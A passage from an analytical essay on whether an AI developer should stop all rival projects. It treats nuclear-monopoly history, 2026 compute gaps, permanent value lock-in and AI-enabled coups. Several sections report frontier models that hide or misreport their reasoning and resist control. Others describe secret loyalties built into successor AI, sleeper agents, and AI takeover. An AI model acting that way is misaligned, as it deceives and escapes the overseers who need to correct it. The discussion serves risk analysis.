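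Monitoring has mixed effects in Tan's account. A leader that can verify its rival is years away can take its time. But a rival that sees the leader is about to launch may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan therefore wants countries to combine monitoring with a promise to share the gains.

### The US nuclear monopoly

The United States has held a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon before. It used the first atomic bombs in August 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949.

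In June 1946 the US offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country. Violators would face punishment that no great power could veto. The US would hand over its bombs only once these controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the US to destroy the bombs first and would not give up its veto, and by the end of the year the plan had effectively failed. The Soviet position was understandable, because the plan would have required Moscow to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while the Americans still had their bombs.

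Others besides von Neumann proposed using or threatening force. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the project that built the bomb, wrote that a ruthlessly realistic America would destroy the capacity of any country outside its alliances to make atomic weapons. President Truman neither made such a threat nor ordered such an attack.

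The US had good military reasons not to use its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union. It had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. In 1949 an American military study concluded that the planned atomic attack on Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. A surprise attack on a recent ally would also have horrified much of the American public. Even as a threat the monopoly had limits, since it did not stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

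American leaders also thought they had more time. In 1949 US intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. But spies had given the Soviets the American design, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it.

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that officials and experts often compare superintelligence with the bomb, but it questions how well the comparison fits. In some ways AI would be easier to turn into lasting control. Unlike a bomb, AI may help design its own successors and so keep its owner ahead. It might also disable a rival's projects without killing anyone, so a government that would never bomb a city might be willing to use it.

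Other differences would make lasting control harder for a country leading in AI than it was for the US under Truman. That country would face several nuclear-armed states, while Truman's rival had no nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union needed years and vast factories to build its copy of the bomb, but a thief can run a stolen AI model on existing computers. An AI model might also resist its owner, which a bomb cannot do. One case can't settle much, but this one counts against expecting a government to turn a temporary lead into permanent control, because the US did not do so in the four years when its rival could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

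### How large the leads are in late 2026

The US has a large lead over China in computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres for the research group Epoch AI. They counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much electrical power the buildings can use, and combined this with data on chip sales. They estimated that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

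Comparing single sites can mislead, because China may spread its chips over more of them. But its total is also small. Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. By Cottier and Bye's conversion rate, these equal about 690,000 H100s, or roughly 60% of Colossus 2's computing power. This excludes Huawei's older chips and any Nvidia chips in China. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* uses a broader measure, the combined performance of the world's AI computing clusters, and puts the US share at about 75% in May 2025 and China's at 15%.

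The gap in chips will probably last for some years. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia and think it unlikely to catch up. High-speed memory is one bottleneck. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

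The gap between American and Chinese models has been much smaller than the gap in computing power. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre put the best Chinese models only months behind in 2025 and called the American lead fragile, partly because of theft. So a fivefold advantage in computing power had given the US a lead of less than a year. The advantage may matter more once AI does most of the research, because a country with more computers can run more AI researchers. It would then give the US its best chance of a decisive lead, but it would also give China its strongest reason for sabotage.

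Two diplomatic steps could reduce the danger of a race, but neither would stop one side from pulling ahead. The US and China have agreed to keep AI from controlling their nuclear weapons, although Mateusz warned in 2025 that the US might reverse this. Kahl and Mitre proposed that the two countries also share information about AI incidents and safety practices.

Leads between firms are harder to see, because Anthropic and OpenAI have not released their strongest models. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other math problems. Outsiders who judge the race by public models may therefore misjudge it badly, which supports Wildeford and Delaney's doubts about whether rivals would know when to strike.

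But the two firms share this position, so neither has a monopoly even within the US. Their employees also told Mills that the strongest models are difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hide their reasoning or give a false account of it. A firm can't safely use such a model to take control of everyone else's AI. The US government doesn't simply command these firms. Segal says the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while still using its AI in military operations.

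Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, argues that one or two actors may find it harder to dominate AI as more governments pay for their own systems. However, Bego leaves AGI out of the analysis, and a sudden acceleration could widen the gap between the leaders and everyone else.

On this evidence, a complete monopoly is unlikely, and an incomplete one is much easier to imagine. To get a complete monopoly, the winner would have to pull far ahead of the next project, prevent theft of its model, survive sabotage, overcome or outbargain nuclear-armed states, and have an AI that follows its instructions. If each of these five conditions had a 60% chance given that the earlier ones were met, the chance of meeting all five would be about 8%. That figure may be too low, because an AI capable enough for one of these tasks would probably be good at several others.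 But the chance of overcoming or outbargaining nuclear-armed states could easily be below 60%.

The developer in the running example gave the secure state a 50% chance and a partial exit 15%. If it shifts 30 percentage points of probability from the secure state to the partial exit, the gamble's value falls from 0.69 to 0.60, the same as waiting. This still values the partial exit at 0.7. A leader should expect less than that if it spends the time it has gained guarding against sabotage while its rivals hurry to catch up.

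## How could flawed values become permanent?

If a developer or government gets a complete monopoly on advanced AI, no rival can cause a catastrophe by rushing, so there should be plenty of time to decide what sort of future to build. But the people in charge may still choose badly, and AI may let them make their choice permanent.

### Pressure from inside the winning group

In *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* (2024), Thomas Cederborg argues that a group that shuts down its competitors may have less time than it thinks. He imagines that the group has a limited AI, which only stops the competition, and plans to build a sovereign AI later, which will reshape the world according to a goal he calls the alignment target. If that target is flawed, a sovereign AI that follows it perfectly could do more damage than one that never works.

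His main scenario is deliberately optimistic. A group of people keeps improving a way to make humans more intelligent and, as a precaution, uses each new version on only a quarter of its members. The group then builds a limited AI that removes every outside threat, copies the members into software, keeps them all sane and gives them unlimited time to think. This AI will let them launch a sovereign AI if a majority votes for it. A majority can also take away a member's vote, in case an enhancement goes wrong.

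The members already have a popular alignment target. Nobody has found a serious flaw in it, and they plan to study it for a long time before deciding. Then the members with the latest enhancement notice that it has changed their values. If the others find out, they may take away these members' votes, leaving them no influence over the details of the sovereign AI. So the changed members want to launch before anybody notices. They are the most capable people in the group and probably the most persuasive. They can also make a good argument for haste, that the next enhancement might secretly change somebody's values.

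Binder's timing rule shows how strong this pressure can be. Let r now be the chance that the target has a ruinous flaw, and suppose that study reduces it by 10% a year. A united group with no outside enemies has no reason to launch until r is almost zero. But suppose the changed members see a 10% chance each year that the others will find them out, and expect the future to be worth 40% less to them if that happens. This has the same effect on their decision as a background risk of 4% a year, so they should push for a launch as soon as r falls below 29%.

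Ordinary politics could create the same pressure. In another of Cederborg's examples, a whole population controls the limited AI, and launching a sovereign AI takes a two-thirds majority in a referendum. If 70% of voters favour a particular target for the sovereign AI but their share falls by one percentage point a year, they will lose the required majority in a little over three years. They may decide to launch before they have finished examining the target.

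Flaws in an alignment target can be hard to see. Yudkowsky once proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI does what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. In a later version, simulated delegates negotiate on behalf of everyone, and if they fail to agree, one person chosen at random decides everything. If someone sincerely wants to torture the others, the other delegates will concede a great deal to avoid the random choice. The people who want to do the most harm therefore get the most extra influence, and Cederborg thinks the result would be far worse than extinction. This flaw went unnoticed for years, even though the proposal was fairly prominent.

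A group able to build a sovereign AI won't necessarily notice such a flaw either. Cederborg points out that landing a person on the Moon takes different skills from predicting what the landing will do to society. Safeguards may not help much. He describes a scenario in which voters unknowingly choose a flawed target for an AI, which then makes life very pleasant while gently persuading people, over a few dozen generations, to let humanity die out. The designers have given a simulated "last judge" the power to veto the AI's plans, but the judge is too anxious to object to a future in which nearly everyone is happy.

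Cederborg concedes that every added detail makes a scenario less likely. He uses these scenarios to refute the claim that it is safe to leave alignment targets unstudied. One plausible scenario is enough to do that, but not to estimate how often winners would rush. The shrinking majority is the most worrying case because it requires only a voting rule and a demographic trend.

### What the advice to wait assumes

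In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Nate Soares of MIRI recommends that the winners end the acute danger first and leave the large decisions for later. Once nobody can destroy the world soon, humanity can do as much science and weigh as many options as it needs before it commits to anything. Soares is fairly optimistic about this stage because science has solved many problems that looked hard, and researchers have already made progress on how to hand the decision to a wider group. He also argues that anyone who can end the danger without killing everyone must be unusually competent and sane.

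The argument about sanity is weaker than it looks. Suppose careful groups have a 40% chance of ending the danger without killing everyone, and reckless groups have a 10% chance. If both try equally often, 80% of the winners are careful. But if reckless groups make three quarters of the attempts, perhaps because they start earlier, only 57% are. Somebody who steals a finished AI also hasn't shown any skill at alignment.

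A group can also succeed after its values have changed. In Cederborg's main scenario, the latest enhancement changes some members' values before the group launches its limited AI, and nobody notices until later. Control can pass to different people after the launch, too. A company can replace its chief executive, and a government can lose an election or be overthrown in a coup. The advice to wait depends on whoever controls the AI in ten or fifty years still wanting to follow it.

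The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a "long reflection", possibly lasting centuries, in which people work out what a good future would be before they do anything irreversible. Somebody would have to keep the world safe during that time. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that a central power strong enough to limit competition for that long might lock in values of its own. This is a serious problem for the gamble, because a developer that has stopped all its rivals has already created such a power.

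### How a regime could last

Many rulers have wanted to keep their societies unchanged forever, and all have failed. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AI could make this feasible. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but not superintelligence. Their argument has three steps.

A regime first needs a record of its values that is detailed enough to apply to new situations. Writing is a poor way to keep one, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of a new technology. With AGI, the regime could store whole minds, such as AI systems that have discussed its values at length with the founders, or perhaps emulations of the founders' brains. Since these minds would be digital, the regime could keep several copies and repair any copy that differs from the majority. If each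 copy independently has a 1% chance of damage between checks, the chance that most of them are damaged is 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five. Keeping the copies on different continents would prevent a single earthquake or fire from destroying them all.

Next, the regime needs AI systems that carry out these values faithfully. It must solve the alignment problem, but an easier version than most developers face. The AI only has to be about as capable as a human, and it can be slow and expensive because the regime can ban anything better. To stop the systems' values from changing as they learn, the regime can keep resetting them to an earlier, tested state. For an important decision, it can start fresh copies of the original system, give each a different summary of the evidence and follow the majority. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill compares this to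 conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

A developer making a risky bid for lasting AI safety needs an AI that reliably does what its operators want. Such an AI is less likely to cause a catastrophe, but it is also more useful to operators who want to rule forever.

In the third step, the regime has to survive disasters and enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It can spread its AI systems and supplies around the world, so only a global event could destroy them all. Asteroids and volcanoes threaten humanity mainly through dust that blocks the sun, which AI systems running on nuclear power could easily survive.

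The regime could in principle guard against human enemies by assigning an AI to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computers roughly as powerful as a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the world's economic output. But computing has become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade. If it became ten times cheaper per decade from now on, the cost would fall to $7 trillion a year after two decades, and AI would probably have made the world much richer by then. The regime might not need to watch people so closely, because its main task would be to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or escaping into space to form one there.

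### Why past regimes fell

Many regimes have fallen, which seems to be evidence against the idea that flawed values could become permanent. In response, Finnveden and colleagues examine whether four common causes of collapse would still operate.

Foreign enemies have ended many regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Other countries can also undermine a regime without attacking it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. A world government would have no foreign enemies or richer neighbours.

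Ageing forces every ruler to hand over power eventually. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. AI systems don't age, and medical progress might let human rulers live indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with digital copies of himself. However, the researcher Anders Sandberg estimates that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Most dictators evidently fall for other reasons, so a cure for ageing alone would do little to preserve a regime.

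Technology can change a society's values. Agriculture brought people into larger groups and made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This kind of change would end if humanity ran out of important things to invent. New technology could stop threatening a dominant regime much sooner, since an invention is unlikely to help a powerless group overthrow rulers who control nearly all of the world's AI.

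Rulers have also fallen to coups and revolutions, often because soldiers and police joined in or refused to intervene. A regime with an AI army would not depend on their cooperation, and rebels without military support would have little chance against it. MacAskill adds that future rulers may be able to design the next generation of both people and AI systems. The population might then sincerely support the regime, making surveillance unnecessary.

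A successful gamble would remove foreign enemies almost by definition. The other three causes disappear only if the winners come to rely on AI for their army, administration and perhaps their own survival. They might do some of this simply to keep dangerous AI projects from starting again.

### How long, and how sure

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such a regime, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. They are especially confident about a regime that stays on Earth, because it could accept complete stagnation and would then have very little to learn. To last for trillions of years, a regime would have to leave Earth before the sun destroys the planet. They think this is more likely than not to be feasible, unless aliens interfere.

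These claims are about whether such a regime is feasible. Finnveden and colleagues don't predict that anyone will build one, and they think almost nobody may want one that its own founders could not later change. They also don't claim that it would be possible as soon as AGI exists.

They also don't consider all lock-in bad. People might want permanent protection for basic human rights, or a permanent ban on weapons that could end civilisation. The secure state needs something like lock-in too, because the risk has to stay low. It could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes.

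### Would competition prevent it?

To have an even chance of surviving for a million years, a regime must have no more than about a 1 in 1.4 million chance of falling in any given year. Changes far too slow to matter to a normal government could therefore bring it down.

Competition between societies may remain a source of instability. Holden Karnofsky, whose essay series argues that this could be the most important century in history, names lock-in as one of its two weakest points. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he calls his earlier treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". He expects technology to weaken most causes of instability, including ageing, natural disasters and the difficulty of monitoring a whole society, but he sees no particular reason why it would stop societies from attacking each other.

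Karnofsky describes three kinds of long-run future. Governments might lock in whatever they choose. They might compete so fiercely that the most ambitious and aggressive beings take over most of the galaxy, a predictable outcome that hardly anyone would have chosen. Or the future might stay truly open, perhaps because people take deliberate steps to keep it that way.

He also gives reasons why competition might end. Within months, the first country to automate research could gain a lead equivalent to several centuries of progress. The great powers might divide up space, or settlements there might be much easier to defend than to attack. The gamble is itself an attempt to end competition in AI. So although this objection is a good reason to doubt that lock-in will happen in general, it does little to show that lock-in couldn't follow a successful bid to stop all rivals.

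An incomplete monopoly leaves some competition, which makes a single permanent regime less likely but doesn't rule out lock-in. MacAskill points out that one country could lock in its regime within its borders, and that two rivals could build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them forever. If defence became much easier than attack, several bad regimes could last side by side.

Lock-in may also be likely in the long run, because an open society could lock itself in during any year, while a society that has done so may never get out. If the yearly chance stays at 0.1%, an open society has a 63% chance of locking in within a thousand years. But the yearly chance might fall as people learn to guard against lock-in, and the claim that a constant background risk eventually kills everyone has the same weakness. The argument also doesn't show whether the values locked in would be bad.

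### Would an AI's values stay fixed?

Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about the second step, in which AI systems carry out the regime's values faithfully. Error correction protects stored data, but it can't prevent changes that result from correct learning. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if an AI's values are too, new experience might shift them. What a goal means also depends on other concepts. An AI with orders to protect "people" has to decide whether that includes people who exist only as software, and the regime's founders may never have discussed the question. A fresh copy of the original mind would have to learn a lot about the new world before it could answer, and what it learned might change it too.

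Hanson thinks the idea relies too much on immortality. Firms, cities and nations can last a very long time, but their values often change a lot. Software doesn't age either, but it "consistently rots". These comparisons are only partly convincing. Nations change largely because new people replace the old ones, and nobody can reset a nation to an earlier state. Software tends to rot because other software changes around it, and a regime that controlled the whole world could stop most such change.

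Finnveden and colleagues suggest a cruder way for a regime to keep its values from drifting. It could ban philosophy, or any argument that has ever changed an AI's mind, and in the extreme case it could halt all technological progress. These restrictions would be a problem if the regime had to keep up with rivals, but it has no rivals after a successful gamble.

One hopeful possibility is that everyone who thinks hard enough about ethics ends up with similar values. Flawed values would then last only under regimes that refuse to think hard about ethics. But a regime that fears losing its values has a reason to refuse that kind of thinking.

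The possibility that a regime will slowly change offers little reassurance, because it won't necessarily improve. Hanson expects any civilisation from Earth to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so he says that "forever" isn't the issue. That is a fair correction to the word "permanent", but a billion years of bad government would still use up much of the future that the gamble was meant to protect.

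His better objection is that a single power is unlikely to take over the world. He doubts that one AI project could suddenly leave all others behind. If he is right, a global ruler is unlikely to lock in flawed values, but the developer is also unlikely to reach the secure state it hopes to achieve by stopping its rivals.

### From ten years to forever

A group that starts with temporary control could make it permanent. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders are almost certain to hold power for ten years. They use those years to make another twenty very likely, and those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the leaders have a 5% chance of losing power in each period, they still have a 36% chance of being in charge after twenty periods, or about ten million years. If the risk starts at 5% and halves each period, they have a 90% chance of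 never losing power.

Past rulers also used their time in power to strengthen their position, and most of them fell anyway. The argument therefore depends on AI removing the usual causes of collapse. If the argument holds, the point of no return could come long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. An emergency government that takes control of all AI for ten years could pass that point even though everyone involved may see the arrangement as temporary.

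MacAskill thinks people who hold power would probably try to keep it. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million people. The motive doesn't have to be selfish, since power makes almost any goal easier to reach. Well-meaning leaders might consider it reckless to let a future fascist movement undo their work.

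MacAskill expects people who seize power over the whole world to score higher than most on sadism, narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. They would also never have to answer anyone who disagreed with them, and he argues that moral progress often depends on having to do so. Decent people could make lasting mistakes too. If parents and developers can choose the values of the next generation, they may pass on the moral blind spots of their own time. Some people might alter their own minds so that no evidence could shake their religion or their loyalty to a political party.

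MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, roughly how far apart its possible outcomes are, to shrink by about a third this century. He thinks most of that reduction will come from events other than extinction or an AI takeover. The estimate is his personal judgement, and it includes good outcomes that become permanent as well as bad ones.

The developer in the running example gives the secure state a 50% chance and bad lock-in a 10% chance, so it expects five good results for every bad one once it has full control. That ratio seems optimistic, given who might end up in charge and how quickly they might have to choose. If the ratio is two to one, the chances become 40% and 20%, and the gamble's value falls from 0.69 to 0.60, which is the same as the value of waiting.

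### The 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

People might also give up control voluntarily, one decision at a time. In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry had largely accepted this future. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." Ball wants people to reject that consensus. OpenAI published a version of the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), noting that the views are his own.

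The argument became public on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view argue that once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Mills also cited past remarks by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argued in February that when lives are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But Amodei had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

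Other executives had been defending human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." At a *New York Times* event the same month, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied within hours. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted humans to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.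 *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) adds that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

Five days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 2026). They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. But Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey, or what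 would happen if a company didn't.

The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Both companies sell AI that does more and more work by itself, and both say that humans should govern. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is reasonable but may be hard to maintain, because guarding a border, auditing a ministry and putting down a riot are all tasks. If AI does all of them, the government no longer needs the soldiers and officials whose refusal to obey has ended many regimes, even though nobody voted to let AI govern.

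Keeping AI under human control doesn't prevent bad lock-in either, because a small group could hold that control. A dictator with an obedient AI army would meet Altman's demand that AI remain under human control. Amodei's demand for legitimate democratic processes would rule out such a dictator, but somebody would have to be strong enough to enforce that demand.

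## How bad would a lasting bad regime be compared with extinction?

In the running example, a bad lock-in is worth 0.1, slightly more than extinction. If it is worth −1 instead, the highest chance of catastrophe the developer should accept falls from 19% to 8%. Whether 0.1 or −1 is closer to the truth depends on what the regime is like and who is judging it.

### Catastrophes that leave people alive

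The philosopher Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that people who study existential risk worry about some other outcomes at least as much as extinction, because these would be similarly bad. Bostrom divides such outcomes into three classes: permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination.

Permanent stagnation could mean that civilisation collapses for good, levels off far below what is possible, or keeps collapsing and recovering forever. Bostrom finds the endless cycle hard to explain, because each collapse would have to destroy civilisation without killing everyone.

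In a flawed realisation, humanity develops mature technology but wastes it. For example, machines might replace people but lack conscious experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. Or things might start well but be bound to decay because humanity has split into factions that waste its resources on competition.

Bostrom thinks subsequent ruination, where a good start goes wrong later, may be unlikely because a mature civilisation would have many separate colonies and few dangerous technologies left to discover. Hostile aliens might be the main threat.

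A successful bid to stop all rival AI projects could lead to stagnation, if the winners ban new technology forever, or to a flawed realisation, if they use it badly. A flawed realisation is close to 0 on the scale because it is defined as achieving only a small part of the possible value. Stagnation is harder to place because its score depends on what one values. Bostrom calculates that a billion people living on Earth for another billion years would amount to 10¹⁶ lives. With space settlement and digital minds, he puts the potential at 10⁵² lives or more. For someone who adds up the value of all lives, a comfortable plateau on Earth is therefore worth barely more than extinction next year. Someone who cares mainly about how well people live might give the same plateau 0.8.

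*The precipice* (Ord 2020) describes an "unrecoverable dystopia" as a world where civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form, "with little or no value". According to the EA Forum's entry on dystopias, Ord classifies them by how many of the inhabitants want them. In an enforced dystopia, some people want the regime and impose it on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. North Korea is arguably a local example.

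An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants. The writer Scott Alexander imagines a society with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, but none of them can safely be the first to stop.

A desired dystopia is a dystopia that most of its inhabitants want. The world of unconscious machines could be one, since the machines might insist that they were conscious and that their lives were worth living.

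A regime falls below 0 if it contains more bad than good, so that no future at all would have been better. Alexander's society is probably below 0, while a world of unconscious machines is at 0 if only conscious beings matter. An ordinary tyranny may well be above 0, because most people who have lived under one have wanted to go on living. The moral theory matters here too. According to the EA Forum's entry, a classical utilitarian might call a future dystopian even if everyone lived forever with the quality of life of the most privileged people in today's richest countries, because so much more good was possible.

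A stable but mediocre order like that may deserve a higher score than it first seems. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* that even if humanity survives, the future will probably be only a small fraction as good as it could have been. A score of 1 stands for the secure state, which keeps good futures open but doesn't guarantee the best one. If the secure state achieves on average 20% of what is possible, a mediocre regime that achieves 10% scores 0.5. So a mediocre regime scores higher if we are pessimistic about what free people will do with the future.

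### Does survival settle the matter?

Under Bostrom's maxipok rule, only the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe matters, so every outcome that avoids one counts as equally good and every existential catastrophe as equally bad.

In the running example, the 0.5 for a failed attempt and the 0.7 for a partial exit can be read as the chances of still reaching the secure state afterwards. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, the gamble then has a 68% chance of ending well, compared with 60% for waiting, so the gamble is the better choice under maxipok. This remains true if the lock-in is worth −1, although the gamble's expected value is then 0.58, which is lower than that of waiting.

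In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi give an example where following maxipok does harm. Terrorists have a 1% chance of using advanced bioweapons to kill everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the whole future 5% less valuable. To compare such options, they split the effect of an action into two parts:

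change in expected value = (P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, K is the average value of the future if humanity avoids one, x is the action and b is the baseline. Here the government adds 0.01 by making survival more likely and subtracts 0.05 by making the future worse, for a net loss of 0.04. Under Maxipok, it should still be created. It would be worth creating only if the risk it removed were above 5%.

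The rule would be safe to follow if nearly all futures were either almost worthless or almost equally good. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom himself has written that existential risk is a less useful concept if plausible futures vary continuously in how good they are.

One argument for Dichotomy is that any decent civilisation will gradually find its way to something near the best. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it. Extreme wealth could let people spend more on doing good once they have everything they want for themselves, but some selfish wants have no limit. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Generous people can also be wrong about what is good, and might fill the galaxy with temples to their god.

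Another argument is that there is a limit to how good a future can be. A peaceful world of a hundred billion happy people sounds close to the best possible, and hardly anyone would accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a chance of something better. But even if that is right, there seems to be no limit to how bad a future can be, so some bad futures could still be enormously worse than others.

Dichotomy might also hold if the best use of resources were thousands of times better than nearly all others, because futures without it would then be worth almost nothing. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and in one survey more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. Other evidence suggests smaller differences. The felt brightness of a light or loudness of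 a sound rises only with the logarithm of its physical strength, and in MacAskill and Assadi's straw polls, people generally refused a 50% risk of death in return for an indefinitely long life of the greatest possible happiness. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about whether the best uses are that much better. Even if they are, different groups might divide up space and only some might choose those uses, so the total value could fall anywhere between almost nothing and the best possible.

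Critics of the essay reply that maxipok is a rule of thumb (Bostrom calls it one "at best"), and that finding cases where such a rule fails isn't enough reason to discard it unless another rule works better. The essay's own alternative is to work on any event where today's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, but it argues less for this rule than against maxipok. Maxipok may also be easier to agree on. The US, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but they are unlikely to agree on which values should last forever. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the essay, raises the problem for both sides that people don't know how to reduce the risk from AI, since some want to slow AI down and others want careful developers to press on.

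A more damaging criticism is that a weaker form of Dichotomy may be enough. Perhaps most lock-ins that lead away from the best futures destroy more than 90% of the value. They would then count as existential catastrophes, and anyone following maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. If so, a developer can treat most bad regimes as worth roughly 0 without misjudging the gamble's expected value by much. The exceptions are mediocre regimes, worth perhaps 0.5, and regimes worth far less than 0. Those far below 0 matter more because they can be worse than extinction by any amount.

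### Rule by a small group

A developer that has stopped its rivals would also be well placed to take over its own country. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group or even one person could seize power in an established democracy by using AI that is better than the top human experts at things like designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

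One danger is that AI replaces the soldiers and officials who might refuse to cooperate, and obeys only one leader. For instance, a president might insist that military robots follow the commander-in-chief, and in the rush, nobody might specify what the robots should do if an order is illegal.

The head of an AI company could also order its AI workers to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would build it into the generation after that. Researchers have already demonstrated "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their goals until they can act on them.

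Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. They might use these systems to develop new weapons without human staff who could raise the alarm, or to hack the army's existing robots. They wouldn't have to control the whole army. Some past coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the other forces didn't intervene.

The LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups*, which introduces the report, combines these dangers in a short story. In 2030 the US government puts all frontier AI development into one project to protect national security. The project's director replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. Fearing the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he has every new system built to be secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director's robots surround the White House. Like a developer attempting a pivotal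 act, he probably believes he is preventing a disaster.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, check it for hidden loyalties and share its capabilities with several independent bodies. They recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier, make sure no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup, and avoid centralising AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. A bid to stop every rival project conflicts with much of this advice, since its aim is to leave only one project in control.

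After a successful coup, the leader could replace even the closest allies with AI and would no longer have to please anybody. The value of the regime would then depend almost entirely on the leader's character. Suppose that 70% of possible coup leaders would run a tolerable world worth 0.5, 25% a bleak one worth 0.1, and 5% a deliberately cruel one worth −5. The average is about 0.13, close to the value in the running example. Without the cruel leaders, it would be about 0.39. The most useful thing to know about a potential ruler is therefore how likely they are to be cruel, but this is hard to find out about someone who has never held absolute power.

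### Human ruler or misaligned AI?

The developer's AI might also take power for itself. The running example counts this as catastrophe and gives it the same value as extinction. But in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

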